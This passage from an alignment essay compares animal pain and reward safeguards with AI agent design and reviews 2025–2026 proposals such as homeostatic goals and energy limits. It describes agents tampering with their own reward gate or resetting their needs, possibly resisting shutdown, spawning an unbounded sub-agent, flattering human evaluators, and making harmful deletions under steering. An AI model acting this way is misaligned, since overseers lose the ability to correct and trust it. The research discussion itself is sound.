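A rat can't edit the genes that build its brainstem, however much it learns, but a software agent that can edit files may be able to access the code of its own gate. Most of the safeguards in the table depend on a boundary between the agent and its feedback, which animals inherit and AI developers have to build. People got past the animal boundary once they had electrodes and opioid drugs.

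Evolution can also favor traits with failure rates that would be unacceptable in a designed agent. Suppose a gate ruins 1% of the animals that have it but lets the other 99% leave 5% more offspring. The average rises by about 4%, so the gate spreads. An AI developer may not be able to accept a 1% chance that an agent with access to a power grid ruins itself or the grid. In one of Maass's simulations, a fleet of machines with a pain signal and a memory lost 15% of its members, compared with 55% without the signal. That is a big improvement for a fleet, but a 15% risk may still be too high for someone who depends on a single machine.

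Pain protects the animal that feels it, whereas designers want an agent to do a task and sometimes to let them shut it down. An agent with a strong signal for damage to itself might learn to resist shutdown. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain-related pattern in language models responded when someone directed harm at the model, but not when the model observed a user suffering. Such a signal would not automatically make an agent care whether it hurts people.

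Turner argues that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Pain both guides an animal's behavior and teaches it, but in many AI systems reward only teaches, and only during training. In those systems, muting reward after training doesn't change the agent's behavior, and protecting the reward signal perfectly won't correct a wrong goal the agent has already learned.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

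Several recent proposals borrow directly from biology, and Africa and Ting's conditions also apply to them. One would give agents homeostatic goals. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) presents such goals as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be safe. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* develops the idea by giving some goals a target range and the rest diminishing returns.

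Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two goals. If each unit is worth 1 point, the agent scores 100 points however it divides them, even if it neglects one goal entirely. If each goal is instead worth the square root of the effort spent on it, putting everything into one goal scores 10 points and an equal split scores about 14, so the agent has a reason to pursue both.

This should make an agent less extreme, but it doesn't protect the readings the agent uses to judge how well it is doing. Metoyer's agents had bounded needs and still failed when they could reset them. A commenter on the 2025 proposal also objected that an agent with many moderate goals could build a second agent to pursue one of them without limit while it worked on the others. The reply conceded that this could happen.

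Belikov suggests putting agents in an environment with limited energy, so that those stuck in self-satisfying loops run out and stop. Their situation would resemble that of the mouse that could reduce its pain by starving. The energy limit addresses the third condition by making tampering a threat to the agent's survival. Belikov has not run the experiment, and it would work only if the agents couldn't change their own energy supply.

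*Alignment as Neural Integration* (2026) proposes treating AI as an extra layer of human thinking that answers to human emotions, as the cortex is supposed to answer to older circuits. That would put the trigger outside the agent. But it would also make a person's feelings part of the evaluator, which an agent can influence through flattery.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recommend copying selected properties of the brain rather than all of it, since human brains also produce wars and prejudice. This caution seems especially justified for pain, since steering models towards the pain-related pattern made them choose harmful deletions. Tagliabue and colleagues found that one of those models, with 32 billion parameters, answered factual questions about as accurately with steering (69%) as without it (68.5%), so the steering had not simply made the model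 less capable overall.
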